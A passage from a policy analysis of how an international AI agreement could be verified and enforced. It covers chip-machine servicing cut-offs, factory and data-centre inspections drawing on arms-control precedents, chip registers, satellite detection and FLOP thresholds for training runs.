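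With support, ASML's chip-making machines last for decades. About 95 per cent of the systems it sold over the past 30 years are still in use, including nearly all of its PAS 5500 machines, which were introduced in the early 1990s. To keep the PAS 5500 running until at least 2035, ASML has had to redesign electronics that its suppliers no longer make and recover knowledge that it was losing as engineers retired. The owner of a newer and much more complicated machine would struggle to do this work without ASML's help.

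China's chip industry is an imperfect test of how chipmakers fare without foreign support, because it still receives some. Chiu (2026), in *Washington’s Overlooked Leverage Over China’s Chip Ambitions*, counts 343 DUV machines that China relies on for advanced chips and says allied and American companies continue to service such equipment. Two earlier cases are more informative. In October 2018 the United States put Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory maker still starting up its first fab, on the Entity List. American toolmakers withdrew their engineers, and the company halted production within months. Yangtze Memory was already producing in volume when it lost its American engineers in October 2022, and it was added to the list that December. It kept producing and has since expanded, with help from Chinese toolmakers and foreign machines it already owned.

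Neither company used EUV machines, so any estimate for a fab in Tainan or Pyeongtaek is partly guesswork. If every foreign supplier left, output would probably begin to fall within months, and the fab could lose much of its EUV capacity in a year or so. Older machines would run longer, and a large fab could strip some machines for parts to keep others working. If only American suppliers withdrew while ASML and Tokyo Electron kept their engineers on site, the decline would be slower, and its speed would depend heavily on stocks of American parts.

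In that case, the Dutch and Japanese governments would strongly influence how effective the cut-off was. Washington has long recognised this. In April 2024, it reportedly wanted the Netherlands to stop ASML from servicing some machines in China (Lim, 2024, *The U.S. reportedly wants the Netherlands to stop fixing advanced chipmaking tools*). The American Enterprise Institute report recommends starting with diplomacy in The Hague and, if that fails, suggests that the President restrict the American components and software used in servicing.

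Shutting the machines down remotely may be a faster way to stop them. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML, a Dutch company, could remotely disable TSMC's EUV machines if China invaded Taiwan. Washington could press ASML to do the same to a fab that was exceeding a quota, but an order would have a much firmer legal basis if it came from the Dutch government.

Even a successful cut-off would be a poor substitute for a quota. It would reduce output gradually, by an amount nobody could set in advance, and would affect chips for phones, cars and hospital equipment as well as AI. The fab could give AI chips priority on the machines that still worked. The United States would also damage the plants that supply Nvidia, which makes the threat less believable when the only complaint is that a fab has made too many chips.

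The threat may also weaken as China develops its own machines. Chiu reports that China's leading chipmakers may receive a domestically built immersion machine by the end of 2026, although the design is not yet ready for production. A Chinese EUV machine is further off. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) cited reports that a prototype would not be commercially viable before 2030.

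### Monitoring at the factory gate

Governments have monitored each other's factories before. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. American inspectors then lived beside a missile plant at Votkinsk, in the Urals, and watched its gates around the clock for 13 years. Soviet inspectors did the same at a former missile factory in Magna, Utah.

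The Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk needed constant monitoring because it still assembled a permitted long-range missile, the SS-25, one stage of which looked much like part of the banned SS-20. American inspectors could weigh and measure vehicles large enough to carry a relevant missile and X-ray some of the loads, but they had no general right to enter the factory. The Soviet Union could therefore keep making permitted missiles without showing the Americans how it built them, and a chipmaker would want roughly the same protection for its own manufacturing methods.

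The treaty also dealt with host states, because many of the American missiles were at bases in Western Europe and both superpowers wanted inspections there. The United States owned the missiles and controlled access to them, but still needed its allies' permission to bring Soviet officers onto their territory. Belgium, Britain, Italy, the Netherlands and West Germany gave that permission in a separate agreement with the United States, signed in December 1987. If the Dutch government had to consent to Soviet inspectors at an American missile site, it is hard to see how Washington could admit Chinese inspectors to ASML's plant without Dutch consent.

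Monitoring factory gates is less effective for chips than for missiles. Moving a missile takes a large vehicle, but one person can lift a plastic carrier holding 25 wafers, enough for about 1,500 processors the size of an H100. If half of them work, one undeclared carrier would yield 750 processors, which could supply more than 40 clusters large enough to need registration under the draft treaty.

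An inspector also cannot tell from the outside what a chip does. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this but think AI chips are easy to distinguish once someone can examine them, because they have a large amount of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and circuits devoted to multiplying matrices. Packaging plants are a better place than fabs to count AI chips, because the HBM is only combined with the processor during packaging. Even there, a test for HBM would miss some products. Cerebras, an American company, sells wafer-sized AI chips that use no HBM.

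Reliable counting would probably require access to the production line and its records. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes a hypothetical system for leading-edge fabs that combines gate monitoring, reports on chips and machines, checks for undeclared equipment, verification of designs, and instruments on the production line. It also considers inspecting the chipmaking machines directly, but warns that this could disrupt production and expose more secrets. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes inspectors visiting fabs to determine the number and type of chips they produce, with continuous monitoring as an option.

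TSMC would have good reasons to resist. Its customers include competing chip designers, and a check that distinguished an AI chip from a phone processor might reveal unreleased designs. Inspectors who counted wafers and defects could also learn how well TSMC's newest process was working, which its Chinese and Korean rivals would want to know. A treaty could limit these risks by having instruments report only totals, or by keeping sensitive records on site. But Taiwan would still have to admit the inspectors and require TSMC to cooperate. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) similarly expect verification of AI agreements to need some participation from the countries covered.

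A complete shutdown is much easier to check than a quota. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests using satellite images and electricity monitoring to confirm that a fab has stopped, which would require little or no help from the host state. But these methods can't show whether a working fab has kept to a limit, because it uses a lot of power whether it is making AI chips or phone processors.

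### A yearly cap with South Korea outside

South Korea might well refuse to join a treaty that caps world production at 10 million H100-equivalents a year, even if the United States, China, the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan accept it, since chips are South Korea's largest export. South Korea is also the hardest of the allied chip states to work around, because Samsung can carry out every major production step at home. Rebellions, a Korean start-up, already designs AI chips that Samsung makes on its four-nanometre process and combines with Samsung HBM.

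The parties could still monitor some steps from outside South Korea, but those steps would not add up to a count of its production.

| Step | What the cap requires | What the parties could do without South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | A list of the equipment in each fab | Compile most of it from the delivery records of ASML and other foreign toolmakers, but miss some Korean and second-hand equipment |
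| Wafers | A count of wafers entering and leaving production | Confirm that the fab is running, but not count the wafers |
| Designs | A check of which wafers contain AI chips | Require their own designers to report orders, but not Korean designers |
| HBM | A count of memory stacks | Count stacks that arrive in Taiwan for packaging, but not those that stay in South Korea |
| Packaging | A count of finished chips | Count nothing at Korean plants |
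| Sale and installation | A record of each chip until it reaches a declared data centre | Track imports into their own countries and use US licences to learn about some sales inside South Korea |
| Halt | Authority to stop production at the limit | Ask Samsung or the Korean government to stop, and threaten supplies if they refuse |

US licences would help control chip sales to Korean cloud companies, but they would help less if Samsung made chips for its own data centres. Samsung could design, make and install the chips without selling them to anyone, so it would be hard to identify a transfer that needed a licence.

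The parties would have to estimate any chip production they could not count. If intelligence agencies put South Korea's output at between one and three million H100-equivalents, the parties could assume the high figure and limit themselves to seven million, for a world total of at most 10 million, or assume the low figure, make nine million and risk a total of 12 million. China would have reason to object to either choice, because it would be restricting its own factories on the basis of an estimate about an American ally. If the estimate came from American intelligence, China might not believe it.

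The main response under the treaty would be to stop selling machines to South Korea. This would hurt ASML, since South Korea received a quarter of the machines it sold in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. ASML could bear the loss more easily than usual, because customers had already booked nearly all of its expanded EUV capacity through 2027, according to a July 2026 report carried by the stock exchange operator Euronext. But any machine refused to Samsung would probably go to another chipmaker unless the Executive Council blocked that sale too. South Korea's chipmaking capacity would grow more slowly while its installed machines kept running, and world capacity might not fall.

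The parties would also depend on Korean memory for their own permitted chips. Article VI restricts what members sell to outsiders, but its rules on transfers do not stop members from buying from them. So TSMC could keep using HBM from SK Hynix, even though nobody would be monitoring its production lines in Icheon. If the parties banned those purchases to put pressure on Seoul, they would lose the source of most of the world's HBM and could fall well short of their own quota.

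South Korea could fix much of this without joining the whole treaty. It could sign a narrower agreement to admit inspectors to its fabs and packaging plants, as the European host states did for missile bases in 1987. The other governments would then know how many chips these plants were making. To cap Samsung's output, Seoul would also have to accept a quota and have the power under Korean law to enforce it.

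## Declarations, chip registers and access for inspectors

A production cap covers only future chips. To limit how people use chips, the parties to an AI agreement would also need to know where the existing ones are. Chip suppliers and the US government have some of this information. Keeping a complete, current register that foreign inspectors can check would require powers that only the host state has.

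### What owners would have to declare

Article V of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires each party to ensure that every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents on its territory is in a facility it has declared to the treaty's technical body. Each party has 120 days after the treaty enters into force to find these clusters, list them and move them if necessary. It must record the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them, and update this register at least every 90 days.

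Owners would keep their chips, and a large data centre could stay where it is if inspectors could monitor it. Clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move into shared facilities, and their owners could use them remotely.

Scher and colleagues set the threshold at 16 H100s partly because few individuals own that many. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. But one standard server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips exceeds the threshold, because it counts as about 18 H100s when measured by 8-bit speed. A university department that owned one would have to report it and probably move it.

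The register also has to track chips when they move. A party must give 14 days' notice of any transfer of AI chips, even within its own borders, and wait for the technical body to approve it. If a Korean company wanted to truck 200 processors from Seoul to Busan, its government would have to tell the technical body two weeks ahead, and inspectors could watch the move. Broken chips stay on the register until the technical body certifies their destruction, which stops owners from writing off working chips as scrap.

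The 120-day deadline is optimistic. Scher and colleagues themselves expect authorities to be monitoring sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day and those above 100 by day 100, but they allow two years for clusters between 16 and 100. A government could probably meet the deadline for owners who reported honestly, but finding the others would take much longer.

Article VII adds continuous checks on how the declared chips are used. The technical body chooses the methods, which may include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Operators may also have to declare the jobs they run, and inspectors can rerun a job to check the declaration. Monitoring devices built into the chips could eventually replace some inspector visits. If the technical body cannot verify what a cluster is doing, the operator must switch it off.

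Scher and Thiergart describe one way to do this, which they call compute accounting. The operator keeps a log of what its chips have done, inspectors check the log, and the operator shows that the unexplained chip time is too little for a forbidden training run. The log has to be very accurate. A data centre with 1,000 H100s has 90,000 chip-days between register updates. If inspectors verified 97 per cent of them, the remaining 3 per cent would be enough to repeat the FoxBrain run.

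### What sales records show, and for how long

Sales records can identify the owners of most AI chips, because a few companies buy most of them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing capacity, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten reported in July 2026 that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips could be traced to the companies that owned them. Another 1.12 million belonged to unspecified Chinese owners, and the remaining 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for.

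They describe the 20.2 million as chips, but Epoch AI gives it as the number of H100-equivalents sold through 2025. The number of physical chips differs because some AI chips are much faster than an H100 and others are slower.

Koopmanschap and Barten also report that Epoch AI had identified the facilities housing 15 per cent of the total, but this figure is out of date. It seems to come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which covered 13 large American sites with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by then. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that by September 2026 the database covered 86 sites with 44 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the latest estimate, 46 per cent on 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 30 to 79 per cent.

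Public information therefore locates about three times the share that Koopmanschap and Barten suggest, though probably less than half of the total. Most of the known sites are in the United States, and Epoch AI warns that many data centres below 100 megawatts may be missing. Visionbay.ai's cluster in Kaohsiung is only 5 megawatts.

A supplier may know who bought a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates who owns chips, but not where they are or how they are used. It notes that chip companies record a sale when they deliver to their direct customer, which may be a server assembler. Its figures for China leave out smuggled chips. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, and the original sales records presumably show those chips going to buyers elsewhere.

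Lawful sales and moves can also make sales records outdated. Suppose a hosting company in Rotterdam bought 64 H100s from a distributor in 2024. Two years later, it sells half to a Dutch start-up and moves the other half to Groningen. The distributor's records still show 64 processors in Rotterdam. The sale needs no American licence, and the move to Groningen does not count as a transfer under the EAR. The draft treaty would have required advance notice and approval for both.

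The US government's records have similar gaps. Exporters file details of many shipments that leave the United States, but those filings don't cover a chip that goes from a Taiwanese packaging plant to a Taiwanese server maker. Companies must keep records of transactions covered by the EAR for only five years, so they could begin discarding records of the earliest H100 sales in late 2027. American officials visit some foreign buyers to check on exported goods, but these visits are limited and depend on the host government's cooperation.

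Chips that a host state's own companies design and make may never appear in American records. If Rebellions sells its Samsung-made chips to a Korean cloud company, nobody has to apply for a US licence, and chips that Samsung made for its own use would leave even fewer records. Epoch AI's ownership figures cover chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei, so they would include neither. These chips are a small part of the total today, but they would become more attractive if buyers of Nvidia chips had to register and buyers of these chips did not.

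BIS could help by ordering suppliers to collect more information about new sales, but this would do much less about chips already sold, especially if their current owner has no American business to lose.

### Powers that only the host state has

A host state would need a law requiring everyone on its territory to report a covered cluster, no matter who made the chips or how the owner acquired them. Officials would also need to demand sales records from distributors and electricity data from utilities, to look for owners who hadn't reported. Penalties for false reports would have to be substantial, because an owner who reports honestly could lose physical control of the hardware.

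Some owners would still lie, so the authorities would need power to enter private premises without consent. That power could come from a search warrant or from the statute itself, depending on the country and the purpose of the visit. Scher and colleagues also suggest undercover purchases to catch people trading unregistered chips. They treat this as work for domestic police because undercover purchases by a foreign government would raise serious sovereignty concerns.

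Trade secrets would be harder to handle. A cloud company's declaration would reveal its capacity, and rerunning a customer's job could expose the customer's code and data. Article X of the draft requires precautions to protect commercial secrets, but it also requires the technical body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. A Korean company's declaration would therefore reach the Chinese government. If Korean law protected any of that information, the National Assembly would have to create an exception, or Seoul would have to negotiate a narrower text.

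The draft relies on whistleblowers to reveal what inspectors miss. It voids confidentiality agreements that would stop people reporting violations, forbids retaliation and requires parties to offer asylum. Washington could pay an SK Hynix engineer for information about a hidden cluster and give her a visa, but it could not stop a Korean court from enforcing her employment contract or a Korean prosecutor from charging her. Scher and colleagues point out that the nuclear safeguards system has no whistleblower protection, so informants depend on domestic law.

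Governments already station their own officials in private plants. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. Admitting foreign officials takes more, because they need visas, some immunity from local courts and a legal right to enter that the owner cannot refuse. For challenge inspections, the draft requires the host state to provide access within 24 hours of the Executive Council's decision, up to 20 times a year. A government could hardly meet that deadline if it first had to find a legal basis for entering the building.

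The draft also treats host states less favourably than its two leaders, the United States and China. The Council must agree to a challenge inspection by consensus, so China could block one in Shenzhen and the United States one in Texas. The Netherlands could not block one in Veldhoven unless it had a seat on the Council, although it could object to individual inspectors.

### How the Chemical Weapons Convention does it

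The Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest precedent for a chip register because it governs an industry whose products are mostly harmless. It entered into force in 1997 and has 193 parties. Its inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague.

Article VI of the Convention allows companies to make toxic chemicals for peaceful purposes but makes their plants subject to declaration and inspection. The duties depend on the chemical and the quantity. For example, a government must declare any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes a year of phosgene, which was a poison gas in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. Each government collects the figures from its companies and reports them to the OPCW within 90 days of the end of the year. It also declares some planned production in advance. A chip register could work in much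 the same way, with H100-equivalents in place of tonnes.

Scher and colleagues cite the 97 chemical weapons production facilities that parties have declared, most of which have been destroyed under verification. Inspections of ordinary industry are more relevant to data centres because they take place in working commercial plants. Before the pandemic, the OPCW carried out 241 such inspections a year among roughly 5,000 eligible sites, so an average site could expect a visit about once in twenty years, although inspectors visited riskier sites more often. Most plants received two to five days' notice.

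This system is much lighter than the continuous monitoring in the AI draft, which might also have to cover more sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide that use more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s. Many of them contain few or no AI chips, but someone would have to find out which.

The Convention also has challenge inspections, and Scher and colleagues modelled theirs on them but changed an important detail. Under the Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council votes within 12 hours to stop it, so the suspected country cannot block it alone. No government requested one in the Convention's first 25 years.

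Article VII of the Convention requires each party to apply these duties to people and companies through its own law, and to set up a national authority to deal with the OPCW. By 2018, 21 years after the Convention took effect, only about three-fifths of parties had reported laws covering all the measures the OPCW considered basic. Some of the others had little or no chemical industry, so the gap was less serious than it sounds.

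The United States also made its declarations late. It ratified the Convention in April 1997 and should have declared its chemical industry within about a month. Congress did not pass the implementing law until October 1998, the detailed regulations followed at the end of 1999, and American companies made their first declarations in 2000. If one of the allied chip states began writing its law only after ratifying an AI agreement, it would almost certainly miss the 120-day deadline. The US law also lets the President refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories abroad.

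Japan moved faster, partly because the Aum Shinrikyo cult released sarin in the Tokyo subway in March 1995. Within weeks the Diet had passed the Act on the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and the Regulation of Specific Chemicals, and Japan ratified the Convention that September. The Act requires companies to get government permission to make or use the most dangerous chemicals and to report their quantities of many others. It also gives international inspectors the right to enter plants with Japanese officials present, examine records, question staff and take samples, and it makes obstructing them an offence.

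Much of the Act could be adapted for a data centre in Hokkaido. It already combines compulsory reports, penalties and a right of entry for foreign inspectors, and Japanese companies have been subject to it for three decades. But its inspectors visit for a few days at most. A law that allowed permanent cameras and resident Chinese officials would go much further, and the Diet would probably ask what Japan received in return.

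The precedent does not cover Taiwan, because Taiwan is not a party to the Convention and the OPCW does not inspect chemical plants there. An AI agreement would need something closer to Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear inspections.

Nuclear safeguards also come closer to the continuous monitoring that the AI draft calls for. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 declared facilities. Scher and colleagues quote its figures of over 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and more than 23,000 seals on equipment and material. The agency operates this equipment under agreements with the states concerned.

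A wider duty to declare can reveal work that satellites cannot see, as it did in South Korea. In February 2004 the country brought into force an additional protocol with the IAEA, which required it to declare more of its nuclear research. That August it disclosed that government scientists had secretly enriched about 200 milligrams of uranium in 2000, far too little for a weapon.

### Could satellites do the job instead?

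Intelligence agencies could find many of the largest AI data centres without anyone's permission. These buildings need substations, rows of backup generators and a great deal of cooling equipment, all of which satellites can photograph. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which software found every data centre above 10 megawatts (about 10,000 H100-equivalents) in satellite images but missed all four of the smaller ones in the sample. Epoch AI has located nearly half of the world's AI computing power using mostly public sources, and intelligence agencies should be able to do better.

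Smaller sites are much harder to find. The table shows what is visible at each size, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. It also gives estimates by Scher and colleagues of how long a cluster would take to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft's limit for training new models. These estimates assume 8-bit calculations at half the theoretical maximum speed.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | What an outside observer could see |
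|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | A very large site that is difficult to conceal |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a building of this size |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 4 months | Ordinary air conditioning, since the cluster fits in a 12-metre container |

A cluster of 1,000 chips could break the draft's limit in under two weeks and still resemble a supermarket in overhead images. Electricity records would not reliably expose a cluster of 100 chips, because millions of commercial customers use similar amounts of power. Several small sites could also work together on one training run, which is partly why Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres.

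The case for relying on satellites is stronger if the treaty sets a higher limit. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban only training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. At the speeds in the table, 1,000 H100-equivalents would need about 32 years to reach that limit, and 10,000 would need just over three. A cheat would want a site with closer to 100,000, which satellites have a good chance of finding. This advantage would shrink as better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with less computing.

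Deliberate concealment weakens this argument. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out, though they consider the upper end difficult. Some large buildings are hard to assess even when nobody is hiding them. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious external cooling fans but can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium AI chips.

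Satellites also cannot provide the information that a register needs. Epoch AI, which works largely from photographs, expects about four-fifths of its estimates of the power for a site's computing equipment to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. At a site with 100,000 processors, that margin could leave tens of thousands in doubt. Images also cannot show the chips' serial numbers, or whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one.

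When intelligence identifies a suspicious building, someone has to go inside to check it. The Dutch or Japanese authorities would probably help if Washington asked, at least for a serious suspicion, but they would need a lawful way to enter private property. China would also want access that did not depend on Washington's relations with its allies. Some governments may refuse, as North Korea did in 1993. The IAEA demanded a special inspection of two North Korean sites that February, after receiving American satellite images. North Korea kept the inspectors out and announced the next month that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

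## Limits on training runs and total computing power

Once governments know where the chips are, they can try to limit how people use them. Proposals for AI agreements contain three such limits. Each requires different information and a different legal power, though people often treat them as one.

A training cap limits how much computation, measured in FLOP, anyone may use to train one model. A capacity cap limits how much AI hardware a country may have, measured in H100-equivalents or operations per second, regardless of how the hardware is used. A prior approval rule sets no fixed maximum but requires developers to get permission before starting any training run above a certain size.

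These limits would apply differently to ABCI 3.0, a supercomputer belonging to AIST, a Japanese government research institute. It has 6,128 Nvidia H200 chips, which calculate as fast as H100s but have more memory. A capacity cap would count all 6,128 chips, even if they were switched off. A training cap would apply only when someone started a run above the limit, so users could train any number of models just below it. Under prior approval, they could train a large model once officials had accepted the plan.

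The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues combines a training cap with prior approval. It sets no limit on any country's computing capacity, only an optional limit on how many chips the world makes each year. The AI Diffusion Rule's ceilings on new supply came closer to capping capacity.

### Where the proposals set their thresholds

Article IV of the draft bans new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The limit is 10²³ FLOP for further training of a finished model, including any model that existed before the agreement. Runs above 10²² FLOP need approval, and smaller runs have no oversight. The treaty's technical body can allow exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

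To get approval, the host government must report the run before it starts, estimate its size and give the technical body access to all the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then both approve the run in writing. They also check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. Once training begins, the technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause. The Japanese or South Korean government would have to file the report but would have no vote on whether the run went ahead.

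The draft's method of counting operations closes one loophole. Chips work faster on less precise numbers, so a developer might switch from 16-bit to 8-bit calculations and argue that each should count as half an operation. Scher and colleagues define the count as the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so switching would not lower it. However, the draft has no rule for adding up successive rounds of further training. A developer could propose several rounds of 9 × 10²² FLOP, and the inspectors would have to decide whether to treat them as one.

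These thresholds are low. MIRI, which published the draft, estimates in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* that a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would cost around a million dollars, and that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that much computation. MIRI argues for caution because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model would need, and testing a model after it is finished may be too late. People could keep using models that already exceed the limit. There were between 50 and 100 of these in mid-2025.

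At least one company in an allied chip state has already trained a model above the limit. SK Telecom, a Korean mobile operator, trained A.X K1 on roughly 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The model has 519 billion parameters, about 33 billion of which are active for any one token. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so the run used around 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. SK Telecom was still not at the frontier, since with step-by-step reasoning turned off, A.X K1 scored below two Chinese rivals, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GLM-4.6, on code generation, according to the *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026). Under the draft, SK Telecom could keep using A.X K1 but could not train a successor of the same size.

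Other proposals would allow much larger training runs. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, suggests a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times higher, with reporting from 10²⁵. He would also limit the speed at which a model runs to 10²⁰ operations a second, about what 50,000 H100s can reach at full 8-bit speed. This limit applies to each AI system rather than to a country's total capacity, so a country could host any number of them. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) relies on approval instead of a cap. Developers would face extra scrutiny above 10²⁶ FLOP, a threshold meant to rise over time, and only those that accepted oversight could train potentially risky systems.

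Both milder proposals depend on host states. Aguirre wants "jurisdictions hosting AI systems" to impose his caps, and Belfield starts from domestic regulation.

### How long it takes to reach a limit

An H100 can perform up to 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Training never reaches that peak, so Scher and colleagues assume half of it, which they call realistic but optimistic. That gives about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for one chip and 1.58 × 10¹⁶ for sixteen. At that rate, sixteen chips take 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days, to perform 10²² operations. The other times are calculated the same way.

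| Cluster | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 7.3 days | 2 years | 200 years | 2,000 years |
| ABCI 3.0 (6,128 H200s) | 27 minutes | 46 hours | 191 days | 5.2 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 117 days | 3.2 years |

ABCI 3.0 could exceed the draft's limit in a weekend. With 16-bit numbers and 30 per cent of peak speed, which is closer to ordinary practice, it would take about six days. To reach Aguirre's limit, AIST would have to train one model on the whole machine for at least five years, and by then the chips would be obsolete.

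A limit of 10²⁴ would therefore affect public research computers and many mid-sized companies, while a limit of 10²⁷ would affect only the owners of very large clusters, leaving far fewer people to supervise.

The low threshold might also have to fall further. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability drops by about two-thirds each year, and suspects that the recent pace is faster. At the estimated rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in two years would achieve what takes nine times as much computation today. Caps on computing would only partly slow this progress. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) found that about half of the past improvements in training methods it examined would have been possible on eight H100s.

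The draft treaty lets the head of the technical body change a threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. A training run in Eindhoven could therefore become illegal under the treaty overnight, and Dutch law would have to apply the new threshold just as quickly.

### Who owns the computing power

The allied chip states make much of the world's AI hardware but host little of it. In May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the performance in Epoch AI's survey of GPU clusters and China had 15 per cent, while Japan's share was marginal. Epoch AI also estimates that the five largest American cloud companies own 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. That share includes their data centres abroad, and the estimate does not break it down by country.

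Published figures for the four states cover individual projects, so any national total is a rough guess.

South Korea has the largest plans. In November 2026, after the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive raised doubts, the science minister said that Nvidia still intended to supply up to 260,000 GPUs, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia confirms planned supply of GPUs to S. Korea despite Huang's resignation* (2026). When Nvidia announced the plan in 2025, it allotted up to 50,000 each to the government, Samsung, SK Group and Hyundai, and 60,000 to the internet company Naver. A current Nvidia chip has roughly 2.25 times the 8-bit speed of an H100, so all 260,000 would equal nearly 600,000 H100s. If Samsung put its 50,000 into one cluster, it could reach even the 10²⁷ limit in about three and a half months.

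The Korean government already has 10,104 GPUs, bought with a 2025 supplementary budget. Telecompaper's *Half of South Korea's government-backed GPUs remain unused* lists 7,848 B200s and 2,256 H200s, together equivalent to about 20,000 H100s. They serve 215 projects in companies, universities and research institutes. Only 51.8 per cent of the GPUs were in use in September, although CNA's *South Korea says Nvidia issues won't affect contracted GPU supplies* (2026) reports that a vice minister said in November that the chips had arrived and were in use.

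The government is buying another 10,000 GPUs through Naver Cloud, Samsung SDS and the start-up Elice, according to 최 (2026), in *정부, 초당 '3경 5000조번 연산' 베라루빈 등 최신 GPU 1만장 공급*. In August, work began on a national computing centre in Haenam, in the south-west, with room for 15,000 AI chips, according to 한 (2026), in *[현장] "AI 공급망 핵심 국가로"…정부·민간 협력 '국가AI컴퓨팅센터' 착공*. Tech Times' *Naver, Nvidia Seal 1GW AI Factory Plan* (2026) reports that Naver plans 55 megawatts of AI computing in Sejong in 2027 and 200 megawatts by 2028. Epoch AI lists a planned 3-gigawatt site at about 5.1 million H100-equivalents, but derives that figure from the promised power supply.

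Japan's capacity is more mixed. It includes ABCI 3.0. SoftBank, a Japanese telecoms and investment group, said in July 2025 that it had more than 10,000 Nvidia GPUs. American cloud companies are also large investors, and Amazon alone has promised to spend ¥2.26 trillion on Japanese data centres by 2027.

The known clusters in Taiwan are smaller. Visionbay.ai's 5-megawatt cluster in Kaohsiung probably amounts to about 5,000 H100-equivalents, and the state's high-performance computing centre has a cluster of about 1,760 H200s. Taiwan also has Nvidia's Taipei-1 and Google and Amazon data centres.

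American companies own most of the large data centres in the Netherlands, including Google's at Eemshaven and Microsoft's at Middenmeer. The national research computer, Snellius, has only a few hundred H100s, though a public AI supercomputer is planned for Groningen. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects at least one Dutch site above 500 megawatts by 2031, assuming companies carry out most of their announced plans.

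Supercomputer rankings by country can mislead. *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* lists ISEG2 under the Netherlands. The machine performs 202 quadrillion operations a second on the TOP500 benchmark. Its owner, Nebius, has its headquarters in Amsterdam but operates data centres in several countries, including a large one in Finland. A treaty duty based on territory would fall on whichever country houses the machine.

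Ownership affects how much pressure Washington can apply. Congress could forbid Microsoft to exceed a training cap in Middenmeer and punish the parent company if it did. Pressure on a local company depends on what that company has to lose. SoftBank has enormous investments in the United States and Samsung has fabs in Texas, so both would hesitate to defy an American order. Naver has less at stake there, and AIST has almost nothing at stake except future chip orders.

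Chips designed locally could weaken that last form of pressure. The Korean company Rebellions advertises an 8-bit speed for its newest chip that is about the same as an H100's. FuriosaAI, also Korean, designs AI chips that TSMC makes. Preferred Networks in Tokyo designs its own MN-Core processors, and Axelera AI in Eindhoven also designs AI chips. Most of these products are for running finished models. Training a large model also requires fast links between thousands of chips and software that keeps them working together, and Nvidia is far ahead in both. For the next few years, almost any very large training run in these countries will probably use American-designed chips.

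### Could a US licence condition replace a training cap?

BIS could restore its worldwide licence requirement for AI chips and require every buyer to promise not to use the chips in any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, to ask BIS before starting one above 10²², and to hold anyone who rents the chips to the same terms. American exporters already have to inform affected companies of licence conditions in writing. If a buyer broke its promise, BIS could refuse it further chips or put it on the Entity List.

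This would be a serious constraint in South Korea. If Hyundai broke the condition in 2027, it would risk losing every chip it expected in 2028. Most Korean companies would probably obey as long as they want large numbers of new Nvidia chips each year. The condition would also go much further than BIS's May 2025 policy statement on training, which concerns weapons and military intelligence.

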